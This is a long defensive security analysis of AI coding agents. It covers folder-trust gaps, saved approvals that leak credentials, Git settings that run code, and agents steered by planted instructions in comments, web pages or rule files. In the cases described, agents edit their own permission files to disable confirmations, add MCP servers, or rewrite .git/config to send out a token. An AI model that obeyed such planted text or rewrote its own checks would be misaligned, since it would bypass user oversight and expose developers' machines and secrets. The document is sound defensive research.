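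Immersive Labs says that no prompt appeared for the new server. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's documented requirement that project servers be approved separately. An earlier choice to approve all servers or an approval in the project's settings could explain the result, but Immersive Labs mentions neither. Anthropic documented in November 2026 that a cloned repository's own approvals have no effect in an untrusted folder, where its servers stay pending. That protection ends once the user trusts the folder, so a later branch could add both a server and the setting that approves it.

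In its reply to Immersive Labs, Anthropic did not dispute the test result. It said the behaviour was "working as designed" because trusting a folder covers the repository's configuration and anything later checked out into that folder, "including other branches". It compared this to Workspace Trust in VS Code, which does not prompt again when new files arrive, and said the trust prompt's threat model does not include malicious branches and pull requests. It added that sign-in is not a security boundary for local MCP servers.

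The comparison with VS Code is accurate, and a consistent rule is easier for users to learn. But Anthropic's answer to Belt relied on the standing of people whose changes a project has merged, and nobody has accepted the change in this case. As Immersive Labs argues, trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. The maintainer checked out the branch to decide whether to accept it, yet the stranger's program starts when the maintainer opens the tool meant to help read the changes.

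Immersive Labs proposes that, when the user trusts a folder, the harness hash every configuration file that can start a program. At each later launch, the harness would check the files against those hashes and, if a file had changed, withdraw trust, name the file and ask the user again. The maintainer would then learn, before any server started, that the stranger's branch had changed `.mcp.json`.

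The report concedes that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes, and that some users would click through the extra prompts. The first problem matters little if the attacker can only put files in the repository and the harness keeps the hashes elsewhere. The second is more serious, because developers may switch branches several times a day, and a harness that remembered only one version would prompt them every time they returned to the main branch. The harness could instead remember every version the user has approved and prompt only for unfamiliar configuration. Showing the changed lines would also help, since a user can judge one new command more easily than a whole project.

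These hashes would still miss a change to a script that an unchanged server entry runs. Until Anthropic changes its permission model, Immersive Labs advises reading a branch's changes to `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder before switching to it. A maintainer can do this on the pull request's web page, where the stranger's files cannot start anything on the maintainer's machine.

### Approvals that accumulate

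Users also approve commands one at a time, by choosing "don't ask again" when Claude Code asks to run a shell command. According to Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, this saves a rule containing the exact command in the local settings file. The user grants each rule explicitly, but the rules accumulate, and all of them stay in force until somebody edits the file. A rule saved for an urgent task in March still applies to a November session in which the agent has read a stranger's documentation.

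Such rules are common. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually configured an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026.

A saved command can also contain a password or access key if the command the user approved included one. The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories and found 104,185 copies of the local settings file in 103,617 repositories, iTnews reported in November 2026. About 1% of the copies (1,122) contained at least one real secret, and together they held 1,379 different secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Others included 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud service. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current models and attributed it to Claude Code itself, regardless of the model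 it runs.

Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked, although one affected organisation confirmed that its key had been live. The search covered only published files, so the 1% figure does not measure how many developers have secrets in their local copies. The company's larger total of 2,539 secrets includes some from older versions of the file, shared settings files and saved conversations, so not all of them came from saved approvals.

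Lakera had found the same problem in April in packages published to npm. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them. Live credentials appeared in 33 files across 30 packages. Lakera's higher proportion does not show that the problem had eased by November, because the two companies searched different collections and counted different things. An earlier UpGuard study of 18,470 public Claude configuration files had described such files as free of credentials, but both later searches show that this is not true in general.

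Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, answered that people must have committed the exposed files by hand, since Claude Code tells git to ignore such a file when it creates one. That may explain how the files reached GitHub, but not why a record of permissions would contain a password. Cherny said Anthropic was considering basic scanning for secrets, and he recommended auto mode in place of saved rules, though he agreed with a reader that auto mode could expose secrets in the same way. He also pointed to the secret scanning offered by GitHub and similar services. Apiiro tried two widely used scanners on the 1,122 files. One flagged 564 and the other 643, while 215 were flagged by neither.

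A published settings file also applies its author's approvals to anyone who clones the repository and trusts the folder. A rule one developer saved for convenience can remove a permission prompt for someone who never agreed to the rule.

For cleanup, Apiiro advises first replacing every credential the file has ever held, because deleting the file leaves copies in the repository's history and in other people's clones. To prevent new leaks, it recommends keeping secrets in environment variables, so that a saved command contains only the variable's name, and approving patterns instead of exact commands. Both measures keep secrets out of the file, but only patterns widen the approval to commands the user has not seen.

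Users who save a broader rule also have to consider who influenced its scope, because Yang and colleagues found in October 2026 that text in a repository can influence how broad a reusable permission an agent requests. The user still makes the final decision, and approving the command once completes the same task without adding a permanent rule.

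## Git configuration that runs commands in coding agents

The approvals described so far cover files that the harness reads as its own configuration, but the harness also runs other programs that have their own. When a session starts, most coding agents run Git in the background to find the current branch and which files have changed. Some of Git's settings name a program for Git to run, and a repository can supply those settings.

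### What a clone leaves behind

Git combines system-wide settings with those in the user's home directory and the repository's `.git/config` file. If they conflict, Git uses the repository's value. Developers use these settings to choose an editor, a comparison tool or a program for network connections. Checking every file in a large project is slow, so the `core.fsmonitor` setting can name a helper program that tells Git which files have changed. Git runs that helper whenever it refreshes its index (its record of the project's files), which both `git status` and `git diff` do.

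An ordinary clone copies the commits but not the sender's `.git/config`. Git writes a new configuration file on the receiving machine, and later fetches and pulls do not change it. A zip archive, synced folder or USB stick carries the whole `.git` directory, including the sender's settings. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) notes that web agencies often receive old client sites this way because the client has no repository address to give them.

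An exception to the safety of clones is a project that contains a bare repository. A bare repository keeps Git's data directly in a folder, without a `.git` directory, so someone can commit one to another project as ordinary files, and a clone of that project then includes the bare repository's settings. Claw Times reports that the security firm Novee used a nested bare repository to run code through Cursor, and that Cursor fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-26268, in February 2026.

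### Git's ownership check

Git looks for a `.git` directory in the current folder and then in each parent folder. On a shared computer, another user could put one in a parent folder, such as the top level of a Windows drive, and Git would apply its settings when the victim worked in a folder below. Git's developers fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2022-24765, in April 2022. Git now refuses to use a repository that belongs to another account unless the user lists its location under `safe.directory`. Git ignores that setting in the repository's own configuration, so a repository's files cannot bypass the check by adding it.

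Git checks which account owns the files, but not who wrote them. When a developer unpacks a stranger's archive, the files normally belong to the developer, so Git accepts them.

Later that year, Git 2.38 added `safe.bareRepository`, an optional setting that stops Git from using bare repositories it discovers by itself. It doesn't protect against an ordinary `.git` directory from an archive. The company grith, which sells a security proxy for coding agents, tested this on Git 2.43.0. The program named in the directory's configuration ran both with Git's default settings and with `safe.bareRepository` enabled. It did not run when the tester set `core.fsmonitor` to an empty value for that Git command.

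### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. Seven of the flaws used the `core.fsmonitor` setting. Manifold withheld the name of the setting behind the eighth, one of two flaws in Claude Code. In each case the harness called Git without the model's involvement, and the program that Git started ran outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

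The timings in the table come from *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026). The vendors' responses come from *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), which compiles them from Manifold's disclosure and other public records.

| Agent | When the repository's program ran | State of the fix in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, start-up | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
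| Claude Code, cloud review | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Still open in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Still open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user signed in | Still open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | On the first keystroke | Still open in 1.0.13 |
| Codex | While Codex collected repository information | Command-line version fixed in 0.131.0; desktop version also fixed |
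| goose | During start-up | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Cursor | During start-up | Fixed, without a public advisory that paddo could find |

Five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates, so other people had found many of the same flaws. xAI, which makes Grok Build, closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of one it had already classed as "informative". Manifold contacted Hermes six times through five channels, but Hermes had not assessed the report.

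OpenAI published three advisories on the day of the disclosure. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) gives the text of the advisory on `core.fsmonitor`, which affected both the command-line and desktop versions of Codex. The other two concerned Codex Desktop. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) reports that Codex trusted the repository's choice of folder for Git hooks, scripts that Git runs at set points in its work. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) reports that a file-attributes setting, combined with a filter program, ran code without a trust prompt when a user opened a workspace.

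OpenCVE lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 for the filter flaw and 7.3 for each of the other two. The gap is hard to justify, because in all three cases the user has to open a repository the attacker prepared, and the attacker's program then runs with the user's full authority.

HOL (2026), a security tracker, lists release 0.131.0 as the fix for the `core.fsmonitor` flaw in the command-line version of Codex. OpenAI published that release in May, before Manifold's first report to any vendor on 26 June and more than three months before the advisory. OpenAI also received a report of the hooks flaw before Manifold's, on 2 June, through the hacking contest Pwn2Own, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). The Zero Day Initiative traces the filter flaw to the same contest. As of 1 December, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590*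 had found no source reporting attacks that used the hooks flaw.

The problem was already several years old when coding agents reintroduced it. VS Code 1.63.1 stopped running Git in untrusted folders to fix CVE-2021-43891. In March 2022, the researcher Justin Steven described how `core.fsmonitor` could start a program and listed editors and shell prompts that ran Git as soon as a user entered a folder.

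### The return of the flaw in Claude Code

Sonar had found the problem in Claude Code well before Manifold did. Claude Code originally ran `git status` before showing its trust prompt. Version 2.0.34 stopped this, but Sonar found five other Git commands in version 2.0.50 that still ran before the user answered the prompt.

None of the five was obviously exploitable. Sonar tried the setting for Git's pager, the program that displays long output one screen at a time, but Git starts a pager only in an interactive terminal, and Claude Code was capturing the output. Setting a custom comparison program also failed, because of the options Claude Code passed to Git. Sonar eventually found two settings for checking signed commits that together made Git run a program when it listed the project's history. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.71, and Sonar says the patches were in place by 16 December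 2025.

Manifold reported `core.fsmonitor` in Claude Code again on 26 June 2026, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.196. So the claim that the flaw returned after a fix is correct, at least for this setting. It is less clear whether an old Git call came back or a new feature added one. The blogger paddo read the release notes for both fixes and found no mention of Git or the trust prompt.

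The second Claude Code flaw was in `claude ultrareview`, a paid cloud review that Anthropic had added after Sonar's reports. Claude Code removed some dangerous settings from its Git calls, but the review command did not remove the one Manifold used. On 28 September, Digital Matters still described one Claude Code path as unresolved and advised users to install version 2.1.265 or later.

Claude Code seems both to strip settings and to wait for trust, so paddo's contrast between Anthropic, which strips settings, and VS Code, which waits for trust, is a little too sharp. Sonar says Anthropic's earlier patches delayed risky operations until after the trust prompt, and Anthropic's October documentation describes at least one Git check that waits for trust. A new feature is exposed if its developers apply neither method. When paddo tested version 2.1.259 in a non-interactive session, the `core.fsmonitor`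 route was blocked, but the test did not cover the cloud review.

### ConfigPoisoning

An application can send all its Git commands through one piece of code, called a wrapper, to avoid repeating the fix at every call. DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop Git client for developers who work with AI assistants, had such a wrapper. On 2 October 2026, GitLab (2026) disclosed a flaw, which it named ConfigPoisoning, that still let a repository run code through the wrapper when a developer viewed the changes to a file.

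The wrapper turned off the file monitor and automatic maintenance on every call. When displaying changes, it also turned off external comparison programs and text converters. It did not turn off clean filters, which are programs that convert a file before Git stores or compares it. Git LFS, for example, uses one to replace large files with short pointers. A project's `.gitattributes` file assigns files to a filter by name, and `.git/config` defines the program for each name. Git needed the converted file for the comparison, so it ran the filter.

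The wrapper could not block the filter with a fixed entry, as it did the other four, because the repository's author chooses the filter's name. Its developers had described this gap in a code comment. GitLab opened a report on 27 August. The developers accepted it on 29 September and released a fix the next day, in Studio 2.21.0 and version 1.39.3 of the npm package. GitLab says that several other widely used agent tools have the same weakness and that it will publish details once fixes are available.

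`git status` is not always safe. It did not run the filter in GitLab's test, but OpenAI's advisory on the filter flaw describes a program that started during an automatic status check.

### Why blocking settings by name falls short

A list of blocked Git settings has the same weakness as the list of forbidden file names that Hardy rejected for the compiler. Whoever maintains it has to know every setting that can start a program, including combinations such as the one Sonar found, and has to revise the list when Git changes. A list of exact names also can't anticipate the filters that GitLab exploited, because the attacker chooses their names.

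The list must also apply every time the agent runs Git. *Codex CLI v0.136 Security Hardening* (2026) describes a separate fix for Codex's `/diff` command, made after version 0.131.0 had closed the start-up route. Blocking Git's settings doesn't help if the repository can replace Git itself. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Cursor could run a program called Git from the project folder, and Datadog Security Labs achieved something similar in Claude Code through the list of folders the system searches for programs.

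A repository's Git configuration overrides the one in the user's home directory, so a user cannot solve the problem by setting a safe value there. A harness can override both by passing a value on Git's command line. GitLab recommends overriding every relevant setting on each Git call, with a separate override for every filter that any attributes file mentions. This works before and after the user trusts the folder, but it also disables legitimate filters. With the Git LFS filter off, for instance, large files may appear to have changed when they have not.

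Avoiding these parts of Git is often safer. A harness can usually find the current branch by reading the text file `.git/HEAD`. GitLab suggests that tools that need only a file's contents fetch the stored version with one of Git's simpler commands and do the comparison themselves.

An agent can wait to run Git until the user trusts the folder, as VS Code does. This requires no list of settings to override, and the agent only goes without the branch name for a few seconds. Waiting protects users who refuse trust or inspect the folder before answering. Once they accept, though, the repository's settings apply to every Git call that doesn't override them. Few users would think to check `.git/config` before accepting, and pull requests never show changes to it. Anthropic also lists `git status` among the read-only commands that Claude Code runs without asking. Read-only is a fair description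 of what Git itself does, but a helper that Git starts can do anything its process is allowed to do.

Running Git in a sandbox limits the damage a program can do, whichever Git setting starts it. The sandbox has to cover the harness's own background calls to Git, which ran outside it in GitSpawn. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts. The limits can be strict for a status check, because Git needs to read the project but doesn't need the network or the developer's SSH keys. Fetching and pushing are harder to confine because they may need both.

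A harness should therefore wait for trust before its first Git call and run later calls in a sandbox, with overrides as an extra layer that matters most when the sandbox has to be loose. Until an agent does this, a developer who receives a project as a folder should not run the agent in it. Git's manual recommends first making a clean copy of an untrusted repository with `git clone --no-local`, which does not copy the sender's configuration.

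GitLab warns that a prompt-injected agent can use the developer's file access to write a dangerous setting into the `.git/config` of a project that was cloned normally. The folder is already trusted by then, so a defense that waits for the developer to trust it does not help. NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block coding agents from writing to configuration files, wherever they are. To stop this attack, the block has to include `.git/config`.

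## Copilot, Cursor and Kiro: agents that edited their own permissions

GitLab's warning about `.git/config` also applies to the files that hold an agent's own permissions. In the cases below, the project contained no hostile settings when the developer opened it. The agent later followed planted instructions in a code comment, a message or a web page by changing the settings that controlled what it could do without asking. A trust prompt doesn't help, because the user answers it before the dangerous setting exists.

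Vendors had reason to let agents edit project files freely, since editing files is most of the job and version control can undo a bad edit. But a harness may act on a settings file as soon as it changes, before anyone has looked at the edit. If an agent can write to the file that lists its permissions, it can give itself any permission that file can grant, so the file does not limit what the agent can do.

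### Copilot and the auto-approve setting

In mid-2025, Copilot's agent mode in VS Code could create and change files in the open project without approval, and it saved changes to disk immediately instead of holding them for review. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security research blog, shows how the agent could use this access to remove all its other limits. By adding the setting `chat.tools.autoApprove` to the project's own `.vscode/settings.json`, it could turn off every confirmation, including those for shell commands. Microsoft had marked the setting as experimental, but ordinary copies of VS Code included it.

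In the demonstration, the attacker's instructions were in a source file. When the developer used Copilot on that file, Copilot turned on the setting, which immediately stopped the confirmations, and then ran a command that opened the calculator. The method worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. Instructions written in invisible characters also worked, but less reliably.

The blog's author reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August security updates. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12 as the affected product. The demonstration used VS Code, which is a different editor, so a VS Code user who checked only the record could have missed the flaw. GCVE (2025), which reproduces the record,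 classifies the flaw as command injection. That category fits poorly because Copilot ran an ordinary command after an ordinary edit had removed the check.

Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the release notes for a VS Code update of 11 September, describes a broader fix. From that version, the agent had to ask before editing certain files. By default, these were files in common system folders, dotfiles (files whose names begin with a dot) and anything outside the project. Users could change which file patterns required approval.

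Microsoft also renamed the auto-approve setting to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and added a warning the first time it took effect. It had seen people turn the setting on without considering the consequences, some because they wrongly believed that automatic approval of terminal commands required it. VS Code did not carry over the old value, so users who wanted the setting had to turn it on again. This would also have disabled it in any project where planted text had led an agent to add it under the old name.

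### Cursor and the missing file

Cursor asked for approval before its agent edited a dotfile, but not before the agent created one. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), which contains Cursor's advisory, the agent could therefore create `.cursor/mcp.json`, the project's list of MCP servers, without approval if the file did not exist. This made projects without the file more exposed than projects that had it. The attack did not depend on an earlier approval, unlike CVE-2025-54136, in which an attacker replaced the command behind a server the user had accepted.

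Aim Labs discovered the flaw and named it CurXecute. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attack through outside content that an MCP server fetches for the agent. Text planted in that content led the agent to rewrite the server list, and Cursor started the new server automatically. Cursor presented the edit as a suggestion, but the change was already on disk, according to SecurityWeek's report of Aim Labs' account. Cursor could therefore run the new server's command before the user accepted or rejected the edit.

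Cursor's advisory places the file in the project and lists 1.3.9 as the fixed version, but Abu names `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, in the user's home directory, and version 1.3. The later version number is the safer one to use when checking old installations. The location matters more for the design because, if Abu is right, the agent could also write outside the project, and moving the server list to the home directory would not have stopped the attack.

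### Kiro's first repair

AWS released its editor Kiro on 15 July 2025. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports the same weakness from tests on that day. Kiro wrote project files without approval, and two of them controlled what it could run. `.vscode/settings.json` listed the shell commands that Kiro could run without asking, and a single entry could approve every command. `.kiro/settings/mcp.json` listed the MCP servers, and Kiro started a new server as soon as it saved the file.

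The researcher recommended that Kiro ask before writing files to disk, and that AWS move the list of approved commands from the project to the user's profile. AWS at first made a narrower change. According to its bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), version 0.1.42, released on 1 August, required confirmation for these actions in Supervised mode, in which the user reviews the agent's changes. The flaw had also affected Autopilot, in which Kiro applies changes immediately. AWS later documented Autopilot as the default, so the fix left out the mode most people would have been using.

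AWS also wrote that the attack required "local system access" to inject the instructions, which sounds as if the attacker had to be on the machine already. But in the demonstration, the instructions were in a source file comment, which a stranger can supply through an ordinary repository.

### IDEsaster

Ari Marzouk, a researcher who had also found the Copilot flaw, spent about six months looking for such problems in AI editors. He published the results in December 2025 as IDEsaster, a name based on IDE (integrated development environment). The Hacker News (2025) counted more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE numbers. The affected products included Copilot, Cursor, Kiro, Windsurf, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, and Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* also lists Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Marzouk said he was most surprised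 that several attack chains worked on "each and every AI IDE tested".

The total covers more than agents that changed their own permissions. Marzouk combined planted instructions with long-standing editor features, and some of the resulting attacks leaked data without running any code. His result shows that the underlying weakness was common among the products he chose, but not that 30 products had the flaw found in Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes another coding agent, Amp, that could also change its own permissions, by adding entries to its lists of approved commands and servers.

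AWS thanked Marzouk in its October bulletin but issued no CVE for the Kiro flaw that Embrace The Red had reported, so a company that tracks only CVE numbers would have missed the flaw. Microsoft fixed Copilot in August, but Marzouk wrote in a post of 27 November 2025 that he had bypassed that fix and that Microsoft had released another, under CVE-2025-64660. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces his post.

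### Protected paths

The usual fix is a list of protected paths, files that the agent may change only after the user confirms, even if it can edit everything else freely. Before each edit, the harness checks the file's path against the list and, if it matches, pauses to ask the user. AWS's *Privacy and security*, updated in August 2026, says that Kiro asks in both Autopilot and Supervised mode, and that if the user declines, the agent skips the write and continues with the task.

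Kiro's list protected any file whose path contained a pattern such as `.vscode/` or `.git/`, and any file named exactly `mcp.json`, in any folder. It also covered the files that define multi-folder workspaces, and `.kiroignore`, which limits what the agent may read.

An agent has to ask the user before it writes to its own configuration files. In Supervised mode, Kiro saved the agent's edits to disk as it worked and asked the user to accept or reject them at the end of its turn. Rejecting them restored the old files. This works well for source code, but restoring an old `mcp.json` cannot undo anything a newly added server did before the user rejected the edit.

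A list of protected files also has to include every file that can start a program. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-10591* (2 June 2026) says that Kiro before version 0.11 could still write to files such as `.vscode/tasks.json`, whose tasks can run when someone opens the folder. Embrace The Red had warned Microsoft about the same file in Copilot a year earlier.

Embrace The Red notes that many developers use several agents on one project, so one agent could add an approved command or a server to another's configuration. AWS's August list did not name Claude Code's `.claude` folder. Microsoft's broader category of dotfiles is more likely to cover configuration files for tools its developers have never heard of, though it will also interrupt harmless edits.

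Even a complete list of protected paths only covers changes made through the routes that the harness checks. Kiro's protected paths applied to its file-editing tools, and AWS explained that shell commands had a separate approval process. The older version of that process compared the start of a command with a list of trusted prefixes and did not examine the command's structure. A trusted command could therefore run a script that changed a protected file without triggering the path check. VS Code's review screen has a similar gap. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that the screen's list of changed files leaves out changes made by terminal commands and scripts, and advises users to look for those in source control.

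### Hacktron's test of the repair

Microsoft's protected paths could be bypassed even through Copilot's own editing tools. GitHub's advisory *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (11 November 2025) says that planted text could lead Copilot Chat to edit files such as `.vscode/settings.json` without the usual check. Microsoft fixed this in version 0.32.5 of the extension by validating the paths the agent passed to its editing tools.

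A later finding, described in the post *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, shows in more detail how such a check can miss a file. The researcher ahacker1 had already found a way to run code through a GitHub button labelled "code with agent mode", which opens a project in a codespace (a development machine in GitHub's cloud) and gives Copilot the text of an issue as its task. On a public project, a stranger can write the issue. After Microsoft added confirmations for sensitive files, ahacker1 asked Hacktron, an automated system for finding vulnerabilities, to look for a way around them. Hacktron's *ai-security* page dates the post to 13 May 2026.

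Hacktron found the gap in a tool that applies patches. A patch lists the files to change and their new content, and it can also move a file. Before asking the user, the tool checked the paths of the files that the patch would update or add, but not the destination of a move. When it applied the patch, it moved the file to that destination, replacing anything already there, and wrote the new content. A patch could therefore name a harmless file for the check and write to a protected one.

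An attacker could use this to replace `.git/config` in the project or a shell's start-up file outside it. In the demonstration, the new Git configuration caused VS Code's next automatic fetch to send the codespace's GitHub token to an outside server. The attack worked with GPT models but failed with Anthropic's because Copilot did not give them the patch tool, so the result is not evidence that Anthropic's models resist planted instructions better.

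The post classifies the flaw as time of check to time of use, in which a program checks one thing and later acts on another. Usually, someone replaces a file between the check and the use. In Copilot Chat, two pieces of code extracted different sets of paths from the same patch, so the check would not have worked even if the edit had followed instantly.

The flaw is therefore more usefully treated as a failure of complete mediation, because an agent could reach protected files by moving a file, and no check covered moves. Shortening the time between the check and the edit would not have helped. The confirmation step could use the same parser as the edit, so that both work from one list of paths. A better fix would be for the harness to check the destination in the function that writes to disk, and to require every editing tool to use that function. Capsicum places its check at a similar point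 in the kernel.

In February 2026, Microsoft disclosed another flaw of this type, CVE-2026-21523. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) lists it as a time-of-check to time-of-use race condition with a severity of 8.0 out of 10. It may be the flaw that Hacktron found, but ahacker1's post gives no CVE number.

### Moving the policy out of the project

A cloned repository cannot supply permission rules that are kept outside the project, and the agent cannot change them if it may edit only project files. Kiro's agent did not have that restriction. In *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, Fishbein (2026) tested Kiro's other server list, `~/.kiro/settings/mcp.json`, in the user's home directory. The agent could write to it without approval, so the location did not protect it from the agent.

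Fishbein, of the security company Intezer, and Eran Segal of Kodem Security hid instructions in a web page that looked like ordinary documentation. After the user approved fetching the page, Kiro added a server to the list in the home directory and started it. Kiro sometimes displayed a pop-up about the changed configuration, but it loaded the new version whatever the user answered. In the test, the user had asked Kiro to follow the page's instructions, which made the attack easier than a request for a summary would have. Still, the user had approved only a download, and the server ran with the user's full authority.

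The researchers reported the flaw in February 2026, and AWS told them on 3 April that it had released a fix. They confirmed that version 0.11.130 was no longer vulnerable. AWS did not issue a CVE for this flaw either, although it did for the one involving task files.

Since version 1.0, Kiro has kept the rules for a single project in a folder under the user's home directory, outside the repository, according to AWS's *Capability-based permissions* (August 2026). Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS says this is to ensure that a cloned repository cannot inject permission rules. Each rule now covers a "capability", which is a category of action such as writing files or running shell commands, and applies to every tool that performs that action. Under the old system, a user who wanted to keep the agent out of `.env` needed a separate rule for each tool that could read files, and the agent could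 still read the file through any tool the user forgot.

According to AWS's *Permissions*, updated on 18 November 2026, Kiro blocks the agent from writing to its own permission files or to the settings folders that contain the MCP server lists, and no rule or preset can override this. Kiro still asks the user for approval before the agent edits the `.git` and `.vscode` folders, since the agent may have a legitimate reason to do so. Blocking an edit is safer than asking about it, because a busy user may approve one that looks plausible. However, the agent can no longer set up an MCP server for the user by editing the list.

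A script that the user approves can still bypass this refusal, as it can bypass a protected path, unless Kiro's local command sandbox is active. AWS says the sandbox also applies Kiro's file rules to shell commands.

A repository can still propose permissions through custom agent profiles, which Kiro can load from the project's `.kiro/agents` folder. These profiles can contain permission rules, including ones that allow actions. Kiro does not load a profile until the user trusts the project, and it asks before the agent edits one. As of November 2026, however, non-interactive runs of Kiro's command-line version loaded the project's configuration without asking whether the user trusted the project.

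Teams would lose some convenience if all rules moved out of the repository. A committed file gives every developer the same rules, as Anthropic intends. Its history also shows who changed a rule and why, and colleagues can review the change before it takes effect. If each developer kept the rules in a home directory, new developers would start without the team's rules, and an old laptop may keep a permission that the team has withdrawn.

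| Where the rules are | Can a clone supply them? | What stops the agent's editing tools from changing them? | How a team shares them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary project file | Yes | Nothing | Commits the file |
| Protected project file | Yes | The user's refusal, if the harness asks | Commits the file |
| User's home directory, as in Kiro 1.0 | No | The harness's refusal to write there | Each developer sets them up |
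| Administrator's policy | No | Operating-system permissions, if the policy is in a system directory | The administrator distributes it |

An administrator's policy replaces only part of what a team would lose. In Kiro, AWS lets organisations set rules that override a developer's own, for example by requiring the developer's approval before every MCP tool call. But these rules can only deny an action or require approval, so a company can use them to forbid dangerous commands everywhere but not to pre-approve running the project's tests. Open-source projects have a harder problem, because no administrator manages all of their contributors' machines.

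Shared restrictions kept in the repository need protection from the agent, even when the permissive rules have moved out. An agent that can edit the file can delete a restriction, which has the same effect as adding a permission. The restrictions may not need protection from the repository's author, because even a stranger gains little by adding restrictions to a project that others clone.

Permissive rules are better moved out of the repository, and a team can keep most of the convenience by committing a list of suggested permissions. The harness would treat this list like a browser extension's manifest, copying the entries each developer accepts to a file that neither the repository nor the agent can change. The team would still have a shared list with a history, but each developer would have to answer one more question whenever the list grows.

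## Instruction files that steer an agent without changing its permissions

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md grants an agent no permissions, but it influences how the agent uses the ones it already has. If a developer lets an agent run tests, install packages and push commits, whoever writes the instruction file can try to direct all of that. Copilot, Cursor and Kiro became more dangerous when planted text led them to edit their own permissions, but an instruction file can do harm without that step. In its analysis of Codex, the vendor Backslash Security recommends that developers audit instruction files the way they would audit a Makefile, where many projects keep their build commands.

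### How the files load and which one wins

Codex loads AGENTS.md before it starts work, and the text applies for the whole session, as Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) explains. A project can have several such files, for example one at the root and another in a subfolder with its own conventions. According to OpenAI's documentation from late 2025, Codex begins with the user's file in the home directory, then adds those from the project root down to the current folder. According to Anthropic's documentation from early 2026, Claude Code starts with the files in the current folder and the folders above it, and adds a subfolder's file when it reads something there.

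By convention, the instruction file nearest the code takes precedence over those higher in the directory tree, and the user's request takes precedence over all of them. The harness enforces precedence for settings but not for instruction files. When two instruction files conflict, it puts both in the model's context, and which one the agent follows depends on the model.

Suppose the root file forbids network access during tests, but a file in the billing folder requires a live server for the tests there. An agent working on billing will probably follow the second file. A contributor who can add a file to one subfolder can therefore weaken a rule the maintainers set at the root. The developer's personal instructions come first in Codex's sequence, so by the same convention they have the lowest priority. Instruction files also have no equivalent of a deny rule, which applies no matter what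 other files contain.

### AIShellJack and newer tests

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of these attacks, though it is now mostly of historical interest because the products and models have changed. It describes AIShellJack, a framework that plants instructions in rule files, as AI editors often call their instruction files. The researchers paired five popular rule files with open-source projects and wrote 314 payloads, each describing an action an attacker might want, such as searching for stored credentials. In each test, a script opened a project in the editor and asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rule file. The tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in VS Code 1.102, both set to run commands without asking for approval.

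| Editor | Model | Successful attacks on the TypeScript project |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Cursor's automatic choice | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

When Cursor chose the model automatically, attack success rates ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the payload's purpose, even if it did not finish the job. In a sample of successful attacks that the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% had done everything the payload described. Payloads that gathered information about the machine worked in 91.1% of attempts, and those that sent data out worked in 55.6%.

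Approvals were off in these tests, so they measured whether the agent would comply, not whether a user would have stopped it. The researchers also tried planting instructions to write the harmful action into the project's own source code, and the resulting file contained such code in 277 of 314 attempts. Even with approvals on, prompts for commands can miss this variant, because the code can run whenever the developer starts the program, without passing through the harness.

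In tests on newer models, attack success rates vary widely with the planted text. *Skill-Inject* (February 2026) put instructions into skill files, which an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Attacks succeeded more than 65% of the time against three of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Codex models, and between 41% and 52% of the time against Claude models. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (October 2026) used rule files to steer agents towards nonexistent packages, whose names an attacker could register. In tests involving the pandas library, the attack succeeded 97.92% of the time with GPT-5.5, but in tests involving NumPy the rate fell below 25% on several agents. More capable models were more susceptible, which the paper attributes to their following instructions more faithfully.

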